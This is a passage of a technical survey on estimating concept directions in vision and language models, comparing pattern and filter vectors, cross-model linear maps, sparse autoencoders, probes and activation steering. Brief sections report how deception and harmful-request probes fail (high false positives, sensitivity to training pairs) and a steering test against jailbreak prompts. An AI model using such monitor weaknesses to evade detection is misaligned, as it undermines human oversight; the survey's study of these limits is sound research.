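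*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for perpendicular concept directions. It considers networks whose concept classifiers still work on new combinations of concepts. Under the paper's conditions, changing one concept moves the activation along the weights of that concept's classifier and leaves the scores of all the other classifiers unchanged, so the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular. But this describes an ideal network, and one trained on photographs in which neckties and beards occur together may not meet these conditions. Imposing perpendicular vectors on such a network afterwards would hide that failure.

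If all the concepts are labeled, an alternative that makes no assumption about angles is to regress the activations on all the labels at once. This estimates each concept's direction while holding the others fixed. In the example with two concepts, it recovers s and d exactly with unlimited data, provided that each concept sometimes appears without the other. However, the estimates have more sampling error, with a variance 1.6 times as high at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 times as high at 0.9. The regression also assumes that the concepts' effects add together without interacting. Erogullari and colleagues had labels for all 40 attributes, so this would have been a natural baseline for their method.

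### Separate directions for reading and writing

Doumanoglou and colleagues take a different approach, with two directions for each concept and no labels during training. They model the activation of each image patch p as a sum of several concepts and several distractors:

$$x_p = S\alpha_p + D\beta_p + c$$

The columns of S are the concepts' signal directions, each of length 1, and α_p contains the strength of each concept in the patch. The columns of D are the distractor directions, β_p contains their strengths, and c is a shift that all patches share.

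The signal directions are the encoding directions introduced earlier. The decoding direction w_i for concept i must respond to its signal direction s_i but be perpendicular to every other signal direction and every distractor. The signal directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other. If s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, but w₁ = (1, −0.75) responds only to s₁, and w₂ = (0, 1.25) responds only to s₂.

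Given a decoding direction, the method reads a strength z = w_i·x_p from each patch and estimates the encoding direction by regressing the activations on it:

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\text{cov}(x_p, z)}{\text{var}(z)}$$

This is the formula that Haufe and colleagues used to turn a filter into a pattern, and correlated concepts distort it just as they distort a pattern vector. For example, a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the "car" direction would include some "not tree". Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only the patches in which the detector finds the concept, so they compare strong examples of a car with weak ones rather than cars with trees.

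This can work even when two concepts often occur together, as long as the second is equally common in strong and weak examples of the first. It should work less well for a concept that is either fully present or absent, because most of the variation in z would then be noise.

The learning has four steps:

1. Train a set of linear detectors on unlabelled patches, so that each patch activates only a few detectors. At this stage the detectors' directions must be perpendicular.
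2. Drop that requirement and continue training, with limits on how many patches each detector may claim.
3. Use the detectors to calculate a first estimate of each encoding direction.
4. Train both sets of directions together, with a penalty unless each decoding direction is perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other concepts.

The training also shifts each patch until every detector is at its decision threshold, and rewards directions for which the network's class probabilities are then about equal. This favours concepts that matter to the network's predictions. Afterwards, the researchers name each detector by comparing the patches that activate it with the labels in Broden.

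The first test of the method used synthetic activations with eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors. The cosines between signal directions ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. With the true strengths and only the positive patches, the formula recovered the signal directions perfectly. With all the patches, the alignment should be just under 0.8, calculated from the test's settings. The full method also recovered the directions perfectly, without labels or known strengths. Removing the penalty in the fourth step raised the error in its strength estimates from 0.06 to 0.31 and lowered the alignment.

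The tests on trained networks used the last convolutional layer of five convolutional architectures. In the table, precision is the share of patches flagged by a detector that actually contain its concept. Influence measures how consistently moving the activation along a direction makes a class more or less likely, from 0 (inconsistent) to 1 (fully consistent). "Channels" means using single channels as the directions.

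| Network | Training data | Directions | Precision, channels | Precision, learned | Influence, channels | Influence, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 512 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 1,280 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18 | Places365 (scenes) | 512 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
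| ResNet50 | Moments in Time (videos) | 2,048 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

VGG16 stands out again because it gains the least precision and is the only network in which the learned directions have more influence than the channels. The first three networks share their training data, so the data can't explain the difference between them. The number of directions can change precision considerably. In Inception-v3, precision rises to 0.89 with 1,792 directions, but in VGG16 it stays between 0.61 and 0.63 for all three numbers tested. Something about VGG16 or its training probably matters, but VGG16 differs from the other two networks in too many ways to say what.

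In ResNet18, the detectors were about as precise as detectors trained with labels (0.81 and 0.84), but they found only about 20% of the relevant patches on average, while the label-trained detectors found 60%. The method often splits one concept among several detectors, and combining those with the same name raised the share of patches found to 35%.

This study also gives some evidence against forcing detectors to be perpendicular. When Doumanoglou and colleagues removed that requirement and added their limits on the detectors, average precision rose from 0.71 to 0.83 in ResNet18 and from 0.67 to 0.74 in EfficientNet-B0. The detectors found a smaller share of the relevant patches in ResNet18 (22%, down from 30%) but a larger share in EfficientNet-B0 (22%, up from 17%). These figures concern decoding directions, so they don't show whether the encoding directions are perpendicular.

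Photographs have no known signal directions, so the researchers checked the pairs by altering images to excite a detector more and more strongly and recording the direction in which the activations moved. In about 90% of cases in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the encoding direction. The agreement was clearly worse when they estimated the encoding directions from all the patches, which suggests that using only positive patches helps in real networks too. Because the test starts from the method's own detector, it shows that the two directions in a pair belong together, but not that they represent the concept the detector is named after.

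A small experiment with a watermark shows why both directions are useful. The researchers trained a five-layer convolutional network to recognise three chess pieces, with the word "rook" printed on half of the rooks. The network was 93% accurate on clean images but 34% accurate when every image had the watermark, because it classified every piece as a rook. One of the method's six learned detectors detected the watermark, and its encoding direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern vector computed from labels.

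They then used the decoding direction to find the patches with the watermark, and subtracted the encoding direction from those patches only. Accuracy on watermarked images rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by just one point. Subtracting the decoding direction instead did not improve accuracy, even though that direction was accurate enough to locate the watermark.

Doumanoglou and colleagues did not test vision transformers. Their model could apply equally well to a transformer's patch vectors, but self-attention may copy traces of a concept into patches that don't show it. A detector might count those patches as positive, and the estimated encoding direction would then mix the concept with its traces elsewhere in the image.

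## Translating concept vectors from one image network to another

Concept vectors from two networks cannot be compared entry by entry. The last layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, while a small vision transformer has 384 dimensions per token, and the order of dimensions is arbitrary even in layers of equal width. The two networks might still represent the same concepts in different coordinates. If so, one linear map would convert every concept direction in the first network to the matching direction in the second, and architecture would affect only the choice of coordinates.

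### Linear maps between 27 networks

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted such maps in order to get concept vectors from phrases instead of example images. CLIP already allows this for its own features, because it trains an image network and a text network together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To extend this to another network, they fitted a map from that network's features f(x) to CLIP's image features c(x):

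$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert A f(x) + b - c(x) \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over N ImageNet images, A is a matrix and b is a constant shift. To score an image for "red food", they translate its features with the map and compute the cosine between the translated features and CLIP's vector for the phrase.

They also fitted maps between other pairs of networks. The 27 networks included ResNets and vision transformers, some trained with labels and some without, as well as ResNets trained to resist adversarial images and eight CLIP image networks. All except the CLIP networks were trained on the same ImageNet images.

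For many pairs, the map explained over 60% of the variance in the target's features (an R² above 0.6). The fit was better between networks with the same architecture or training method. Moayeri and colleagues also fed the translated features into the target network's classifier, which usually kept much of its accuracy. Vision transformers trained with labels were the best sources, and their translated features could give higher accuracy than the target's own features.

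Maps from CLIP to the other networks retained less accuracy, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of dimensions in CLIP's feature space. Differences in dimension also complicate the comparison of architectures, because a ResNet50 has more dimensions than CLIP and a small transformer has fewer. When Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to classify ImageNet images instead of predicting CLIP's features, accuracy on related tasks rose by 1.5 points for two ResNets and 8.5 points for two transformers. They suspect that the transformers gained more because their features have fewer dimensions, which makes CLIP's features harder to predict.

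We also can't tell from an R² of 0.6 which concepts the map preserves. The directions with the most variance dominate the average, so a map could fit well and still lose a rare feature such as a timestamp.

A further test compared the 40 directions along which each network's features vary most. These directions matched almost one to one, and in nearly the same order, across four CLIP networks (two ResNets and two transformers) trained on the same data. Among networks trained with labels, they matched across the ResNets but not across the transformers. Similar training can evidently produce similar main directions in different architectures, but the mismatch among the label-trained transformers is harder to interpret because that group mixed three designs.

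### How accurate the phrase vectors are

On a task with 17 categories built from ImageNet classes, transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy using only phrase vectors. Moayeri and colleagues also tested 28 attributes, such as colours and body parts, in a ResNet-50. The average AUC was 0.8, and it was highest for parts and lowest for colours. In a separate test, most networks were better than CLIP at naming colours, but it used only 11 images, each a plain patch of one colour. Most networks barely beat chance at recognising digits.

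These results measure separability rather than alignment. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses maps to CLIP and back, notes that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, so a phrase vector may contain an offset unrelated to its concept. Subtracting the average text vector might remove this offset, but *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) allows for a further difference, in which each concept has one direction for images and another for text.

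### Dictionaries shared by several networks

A linear map relates whole feature spaces, whereas more recent methods look for individual concepts that networks share. They use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels and describe each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one autoencoder on three networks at once. The method computes the weights in this sum from one network's activation and uses them, with a separate dictionary for each network, to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each concept therefore has a different direction in each network but is meant to represent the same thing.

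The three networks were DINOv2 (trained without labels), SigLIP (trained on images with captions), and a standard ViT (trained to classify ImageNet images). Of the 6,144 concepts, over 1,000 were active about equally often in all three networks. Many others were active mainly in two, and few were specific to one.

A concept can be active equally often in different networks but on different image patches. The table shows how often a concept active in one network was active in all three on the same patch. It also shows how many concepts had a close match (cosine above 0.5) in a dictionary trained on that network alone.

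| | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in all three on the same patch | 27% | 34% | 33% |
| Matched in a single-network dictionary | 26% | 23% | 38% |

For the hundred or so most important concepts, the first figure was 50 to 80%. The networks therefore share a core of important concepts but overlap less on the rest. Training favours shared concepts because the weights must reconstruct every network. This makes the count of over 1,000 a biased estimate of how much the networks have in common.

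The concepts specific to DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. Some SigLIP-specific concepts combined pictures with writing, such as star shapes and the printed word "star". Training is a likely cause, since SigLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 learned to match different views of the same image. All three networks are transformers, so the use of convolution rather than self-attention can't explain these differences.

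Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use one shared dictionary of directions for every network, plus a private dictionary for each. They first project the features to a common width with fixed random matrices. For the same three kinds of network, the shared dictionary alone reached an average R² of 0.54, compared with 0.60 when they added the private ones. They also trained versions that included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

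The private dictionaries contribute little, but this doesn't prove that the networks share most of their concepts, because the training explicitly rewards reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone. When Zhu and Luo used one network's randomly projected features to search for the same image in another network, the results were close to chance. The networks' concept directions evidently don't line up in the common space, so a single direction is unlikely to fit the same concept in all three networks. The shared dictionary may work partly by holding separate entries for different networks. Searching with reconstructions from the shared dictionary worked up to about a hundred times better, but success rates were still low.

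In the largest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 162 networks, many of them convolutional, to 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as "animals" or "food". They then scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest score was 0.54. Human raters could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, but only about a fifth of the least shared ones.

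Among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet data, architecture had no significant effect on the average score (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). This is only weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because the uncorrected p-value would be about 0.065 and the confidence interval is consistent with architecture explaining up to 29% of the variation. The test also compares only average scores, so two architectures could each have their own set of recurring dimensions and still have similar scores. The type of training task had a clearer effect, explaining about 60% of the variation among 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images.

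### How a change of coordinates affects the two estimators

Suppose two networks hold the same information in different coordinates, so that every activation x in network A corresponds to x′ = Mx + b in network B, where M is an invertible matrix. The following rules come from the definitions of the estimators, not from the papers.

The group means move with the activations, so the pattern vector p becomes Mp. The signal direction changes in the same way. The within-group covariance Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, which gives the filter vector

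$$w' = (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M p = (M^\top)^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}p = (M^\top)^{-1}w$$

The filter vector is therefore multiplied by the inverse transpose of M, which keeps its output the same for every image, apart from a constant. In the earlier example, which is a special case, stretching one coordinate by a factor of ten shrank the filter's weight on that coordinate to a tenth.

For a case that isn't just stretching, take

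$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (M^\top)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In network A, the signal direction is s = (1, 0), a distractor lies along d = (0, 1), and the within-group variance is 1 in every direction. The distractor is more common in examples with the concept, so the pattern vector is s + 0.5d.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
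| Signal direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Distractor direction | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Pattern vector | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Filter vector | (1, 0.5) | (1, −1.5) |
| Cosine between signal and distractor | 0 | 0.89 |
| Alignment of pattern vector | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Alignment of filter vector | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Cosine between pattern and filter | 1 | 0.34 |
| AUC of pattern vector | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| AUC of filter vector | 0.79 | 0.79 |

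The two networks contain exactly the same information, but network B's representation seems cleaner when judged by the pattern vector's alignment and much worse when judged by the filter's. The pattern vector includes the same amount of the distractor in both networks. Its alignment is higher in network B only because the distractor there points in nearly the same direction as the signal.

Differences in coordinates could therefore partly explain why alignment varied between the nine networks with planted marks, and why filter and pattern vectors agreed more closely in some ImageNet networks than in others. The ranking of the two estimators within each network is more reliable, because a change of coordinates moves the pattern vector and the signal direction together. Whether two concepts are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates, which is another reason to be cautious about training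 concept vectors to be perpendicular.

### What stays the same

Any invertible map preserves the pattern vector's makeup, which here is one part signal to half a part distractor. It also preserves the filter's AUC if the classifier is unregularised.

The pattern vector's sensitivity also stays the same, as in the earlier stretching example, because the gradient changes by the inverse transpose. But so does any error in that sensitivity. Suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate, so the gradient is (0, 1) in both networks. The correct sensitivity to the signal is zero, but the pattern vector gives 0.5 in both networks because it contains the distractor. The filter vector's sensitivity again changes sign, from 0.5 to −1.5.

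M preserves ordinary cosines only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with an equal stretch in all directions. Moayeri and colleagues found matching main directions, but this doesn't establish that M has this form, because they scaled the rows of each map to equal length, which hides unequal stretching. The similarities that Mahner and colleagues used have the same limitation, since they depend on distances between activations.

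A cosine that takes the covariance into account survives any invertible map:

$$\frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} p}{\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}\ \sqrt{p^\top \Sigma^{-1} p}}$$

The cosine is 0.89 in both networks of the example if the activations are first rescaled to vary equally in all directions within each group. This rescaling would make alignment more comparable between networks, but it requires a reliable estimate of the within-group covariance Σ, which is hard to get when a layer has more dimensions than there are images.

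Real maps between networks are often not invertible. A map from a ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions to 512 in CLIP loses at least 1,536 dimensions, and any concept that lies entirely within them disappears. Such a map can carry a pattern vector forward to CLIP, but it can only carry a filter vector back. If t is CLIP's vector for a phrase, its dot product with a translated activation is

$$t\cdot(Ax + b) = (A^\top t)\cdot x + t\cdot b$$

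In the original network, scoring an image against the phrase therefore means projecting its activation onto Aᵀt, apart from the cosine's division by length. So Aᵀt is a decoding direction, but TCAV needs the encoding direction.

In the shorter workshop paper *Text2Concept*, Moayeri and colleagues report that it was less effective to fit a map from CLIP to the other network and translate the phrase vector itself. They suggest in the longer paper that CLIP's narrower features may be responsible. Another possible reason is that CLIP trains its text vectors to act as filters that pick out matching images, while a map from CLIP to the other network is suited to pattern vectors.

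To use a phrase with TCAV, an analyst could instead score many images against the phrase and regress the network's activations on those scores, following the formula Haufe and colleagues used to turn a filter into a pattern. This would give an encoding direction without labelled examples, though correlated concepts would still distort it.

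## Concept vectors in language models

A language model produces one activation per token at every layer, so an analyst must choose which tokens and which layer to read. Researchers call a linear classifier trained on these activations a probe, so a probe's weights are a filter vector. They use concept vectors both to detect concepts and to steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it generates text.

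### Choosing a token and a layer

In most language models, each token can draw information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can summarise the whole text. Analysts compute concept vectors from activations at the last token, at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or averaged over many tokens. These choices can give almost unrelated vectors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, vectors from the end of the prompt had cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.17 with vectors from the last token.

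A token's activation reflects different things at different layers. *From Stories to Features* measured this over 3.3 million tokens in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Near the first layer, a token's projection onto a concept vector correlated at 0.36 with how typical its own word was of the concept. This correlation fell to 0.08 by the output. The projection's correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22, where punctuation marks gave a clearer reading than words did. A vector from an early layer may therefore respond mainly to individual words, and one from a middle layer to the passage so far.

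### Topic, length and wording

Texts with and without a concept usually differ in other ways too. If the honest texts are about hospitals and the dishonest ones about banks, the "honesty" vector will point partly towards "hospital". Differences in length are easier to miss. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) re-examined an apparent change in the similarity of online comments to each other. Simulated comments that varied only in length reproduced 78% of the effect. The study compares embeddings of whole comments and doesn't estimate concept vectors, but length would affect a difference between group means in the same way.

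Wording causes the most visible probe errors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 40 to 80% for questions such as how to kill a Python process. Probing another layer is unlikely to fix this, because the probes in *False Sense of Security* did about equally badly on new kinds of data at the first, middle and last layers.

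The training examples can affect a probe's performance more than anything else does. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes using pairs of contrasting instructions, and the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. Further training of the same network can also change a probe's direction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, further training rotated the direction by up to 35 degrees, though the base model's probe kept a similar AUC on two successors. A difference of that size between two networks therefore doesn't have to come from their architectures.

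### 1,036 vectors from paired stories

*From Stories to Features* uses paired stories so that topic and length should cancel out. Each concept has a named opposite, such as cruelty for compassion, and a language model writes one story for each from the same setup. The two stories share characters, genre, language and target length. Five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models give 1,000 stories for each concept and 1,000 for its opposite.

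The researchers ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, in base and instruction-tuned versions. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and subtracted the mean for the opposite concept from the mean for the concept. The differences are pattern vectors, with the stories about the opposite concept as a carefully chosen comparison set.

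A concept vector estimated from a few stories can detect the concept in new stories, but its direction varies considerably with the stories used. With 8 stories per side, the median AUC on new stories was 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors estimated from separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUC was at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

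Vectors computed from two halves of the data, each with 500 stories per side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. In smaller samples, the measured cosine rose from 0.43 at 8 stories to 0.92 at 128, as expected if sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of stories. At 500 stories, the same rule predicts a cosine of only 0.98. The halves probably agreed more closely than this because each story was kept in the same half as its partner, so variation in the setup cancelled. If so, pairing cut the sampling variance to about a quarter, though this estimate is not in the paper.

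To test whether the vectors detect concepts outside the stories, the researchers searched 128,000 chat conversations and 128,000 passages of web text for each vector's strongest matches. Another language model judged whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. It confirmed at least one example of every concept for every model, and 49 to 54% of all the matches. The test measures precision among the strongest matches but not how many examples the vectors miss.

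To steer the model, the researchers added each vector at every token of the model's answer. They set the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length because activations tend to be longer in larger models, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out. A judge model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, stayed on topic and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2.

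| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, stories by a writer not used for the vector | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Cosine between vectors from the two writers | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Steering score, best layer and strength | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Repetitive answers, strong steering to the opposite | 47% | 19% | 2% |

The models differ most in the last row. The same relative push made nearly half of Qwen's answers repetitive but hardly any of Gemma's, even though detection worked equally well in both.

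Strong steering can also have effects unrelated to the concept. In a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, steering with safety concepts reduced Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering with random directions at the same strength reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the drop didn't depend on the direction. In Llama, random directions had almost no effect.

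Pairing the stories does not remove differences in wording. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that uses only word counts reached a median AUC of 0.986 on the English stories, so a high AUC on stories can't show that a vector captures more than vocabulary. A better test replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns for ten of the concepts. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the one for "utilitarian push" had a cosine of only 0.78. Most of these vectors don't depend on a few distinctive words, though 60 replacements leave many subtler differences in wording.

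### How many coordinates a vector uses

A concept vector could be accurate by most measures and still owe its direction to one or two extreme coordinates. The participation ratio detects this:

$$\text{PR}(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

For (1, 0, 0, 0) the ratio is 1, and for (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 16/4 = 4. For (3, 1, 1, 1) it is 144/84, or about 1.7, because the first coordinate dominates even though all four are nonzero.

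In the middle layers of all three models, the median participation ratio was in the hundreds. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a ratio of about 1,365 (calculated for this report), so the typical concept vector is more concentrated than a random one but not dominated by a handful of coordinates. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports this by showing that flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates suppressed the concept only once about 200 to 500 of them were flipped. But a distractor can also be spread over hundreds of coordinates, so a high participation ratio doesn't mean a vector is correct.

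### The split-half test

Some of the 1,036 vectors are so similar that they might be noisy estimates of one direction. For example, the vectors for "warmth" and "empathy" have a cosine of 0.94. To check, the researchers split each concept's stories into two halves, estimated a vector from each, and used the angle between them to estimate the noise in the full vector. They compared this with the angle to the nearest other concept, also measured across halves so that shared sampling errors couldn't make two concepts look more alike. They expressed both angles as sines.

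Suppose the vectors from the two halves of the sample have a cosine of 0.994, which is a typical value rather than the one for "warmth". The standard correction for doubling the sample gives a cosine of 0.997 for the full set, or a sine of 0.08. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.943 has a sine of 0.33, about 4.3 times as large. In the study, this ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models.

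Sampling noise therefore can't explain the differences between neighbouring vectors. But the test can't detect a distractor that is present in both halves, because adding stories makes the halves agree without removing the distractor.

The test can even separate two labels for the same concept. Suppose the "warmth" vector is s + 0.3d₁ and the "empathy" vector is s + 0.3d₂, where s is the signal they share and d₁ and d₂ are different habits of wording. If s, d₁ and d₂ are all perpendicular and equally long, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.92 and a sine of 0.40. At the noise level above, the ratio would be about 5, so the pair would easily pass the test.

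The study's own data contain a distractor of this kind, the habits of the two models that wrote the stories. Vectors computed separately from each model's stories were about 30 degrees apart (cosine 0.87), although each used 500 stories per side. Vectors from two halves of the same size, each mixing stories from both writers, were only about 6 degrees apart. Most of the gap between the writers must therefore be systematic, and the split-half test does not detect it because both halves contain both writers. Averaging over the two writers reduces this error, but not the error from any habit they share.

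Agreement between the three models has the same limitation. For each concept, the researchers listed the cosine similarities between its vector and those of the other 1,035 concepts, then compared the lists across models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. The three transformers, trained by different companies, evidently arrange these concepts in much the same way, but they all processed the same stories, so shared distractors would also produce agreement.

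### Why middle layers steer best

Each layer of a transformer adds two updates to a token's activation, one from self-attention and one from a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. *From Stories to Features* measured how much each update adds along the concept vector found at the end of the network. The MLPs reduce the activation's component along this vector in the early-middle layers, then start to increase it about halfway through the network.

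| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 36 | 32 | 42 |
| MLP updates turn positive | 19 | 15 | 23 |
| Best layer for steering | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Best layer for detection | 23 | 15 | 24 |

This suggests why steering works best near the middle. If we add the vector too early, the next MLPs shrink it. If we add it too late, few layers remain to build on it. The researchers turn this into a prediction for each layer r:

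$$E(r) = \sum_{b \ge r} m_b^{+} \prod_{r \le j < b} (1 + g_j)$$

Here m⁺ is the amount that the MLP at layer b adds along the concept, counting only positive amounts, and g is the MLP's update as a fraction of what the earlier layers have accumulated. In an invented example with four layers, g is −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and m⁺ is 0.2 at each of the last two layers. E is then 0.28 when the vector is added before the first layer, 0.35 before the second, 0.44 before the third and 0.20 before the fourth. It peaks at the third layer, where the MLPs switch from shrinking the accumulated amount to adding to it.

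The formula needs only the activations from the stories, and its predicted best layer was within one layer of the measured best in all three models. However, the researchers steered only at layers in and around the middle third, so they could not have found a best layer elsewhere. They also judged the best layer only by how strongly the answer expressed the concept, not by the answer's relevance or fluency.

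MLPs shrink some directions more than others. At layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, they shrank concept vectors by a median of 19% and random vectors by 34%. The difference seems to depend on variance rather than meaning, because other directions with the same activation variance shrank just as little. A high-variance distractor would therefore shrink as little as a concept vector in the middle layers.

### Mean differences against trained probes

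*AXBENCH* compares pattern and filter vectors in language models most directly. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. The test texts include difficult negatives, which use a concept-related word in a different sense. Detection scores are AUCs. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the same three kinds of rating as in the story study.

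| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, pattern vector | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Detection, probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Steering, pattern vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Steering, probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The two vectors detect concepts equally well, but the pattern vector's steering score is 2.4 times as high. This fits the theory, since steering requires the direction in which the concept moves activations. The choice of layer matters much more for steering than for detection. In both models, the pattern vector steers about twice as well at the earlier layer.

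A classifier using only word counts reached 0.914, so wording accounts for much of what the vectors detect. The comparison set adds another distractor, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and the model under study wrote the ordinary texts without it. A pattern vector trained on these texts will point partly towards "written by GPT-4o-mini", so steering along it will partly shift the output towards that style instead of the concept.

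The pattern vector is not the best direction for steering. ReFT-r1, a method that trains one vector for both tasks, scored 0.543 for steering with the same kind of addition, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The story study's score of 1.18 for gemma-2-9b is much higher than the 0.322 in *AXBENCH*, but its prompts were already on the theme of the concept, while *AXBENCH* used general instructions.

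A concept can be easy to detect but hard to steer. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the activations of medical models contained weak but reliable information about the models' errors. Adding fixed vectors did not correct the errors, whether the vectors came from mean differences or probe weights, or were added at several layers at once. The models may not use the directions from which the errors can be decoded, or each question may need a different direction to correct it.

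*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports the second explanation for some behaviours. It compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that steering worked better when the differences in activation between paired answers pointed in similar directions across pairs. This agreement, like the ceiling on alignment for planted marks, depends on whether the concept has a single direction. It also varies with the data. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the dataset often explained steering success better than the model did.

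### Very large activations

Some language models produce a few very large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40. In models with such activations in the middle layers, one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are extreme values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at most tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, the two never occurred in the same coordinate.

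A massive activation can turn text length into a distractor when an analyst averages over tokens. Suppose the first token always has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, and the other tokens have values near zero there. Averaged over a text of 100 tokens, that coordinate is 80, and over 80 tokens it is 100. If the texts with the concept are the shorter ones, the pattern vector gains an entry of 20 that has nothing to do with the concept. With a signal of length 5 elsewhere, the alignment falls to 0.24. (This is a new example, not a published result.)

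Leaving out the first tokens, as the story study did, removes the problem. Scaling each token's activation to length 1 before averaging would limit it, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that this scaling barely reduced the accuracy of probes. Outlier features are large at most tokens, so leaving out a few tokens does not remove them. They act like the stretched coordinates in the earlier examples.

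*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) recommends subtracting the average activation. This helps when the analyst has only texts with the concept, because the mean activation of those texts is mostly an offset common to all texts. If the analyst also has a comparison set, taking the difference between the two means already cancels the offset.

The clearest harm so far is to steering strength. In a multilingual test, the story study scaled the strength by the average length of the prompt's activations, including the first token. This average was 10 to 16 times the scale used in the main experiment, so even the weakest setting was at least twice as strong as the main experiment's strongest. At the two higher settings, only "uses first-person" seemed to work, and its answers had degenerated into a repeated "I".

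The evidence that removing large coordinates makes the vector itself more accurate is indirect. A direct test would be to delete these coordinates from a set of concept vectors and measure alignment and steering before and after.

### Recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent models have no self-attention. They process text one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed-size state. State-space models such as Mamba are one type of recurrent model, and RWKV is another. Mamba and RWKV both have a residual stream, so the usual estimators apply unchanged.

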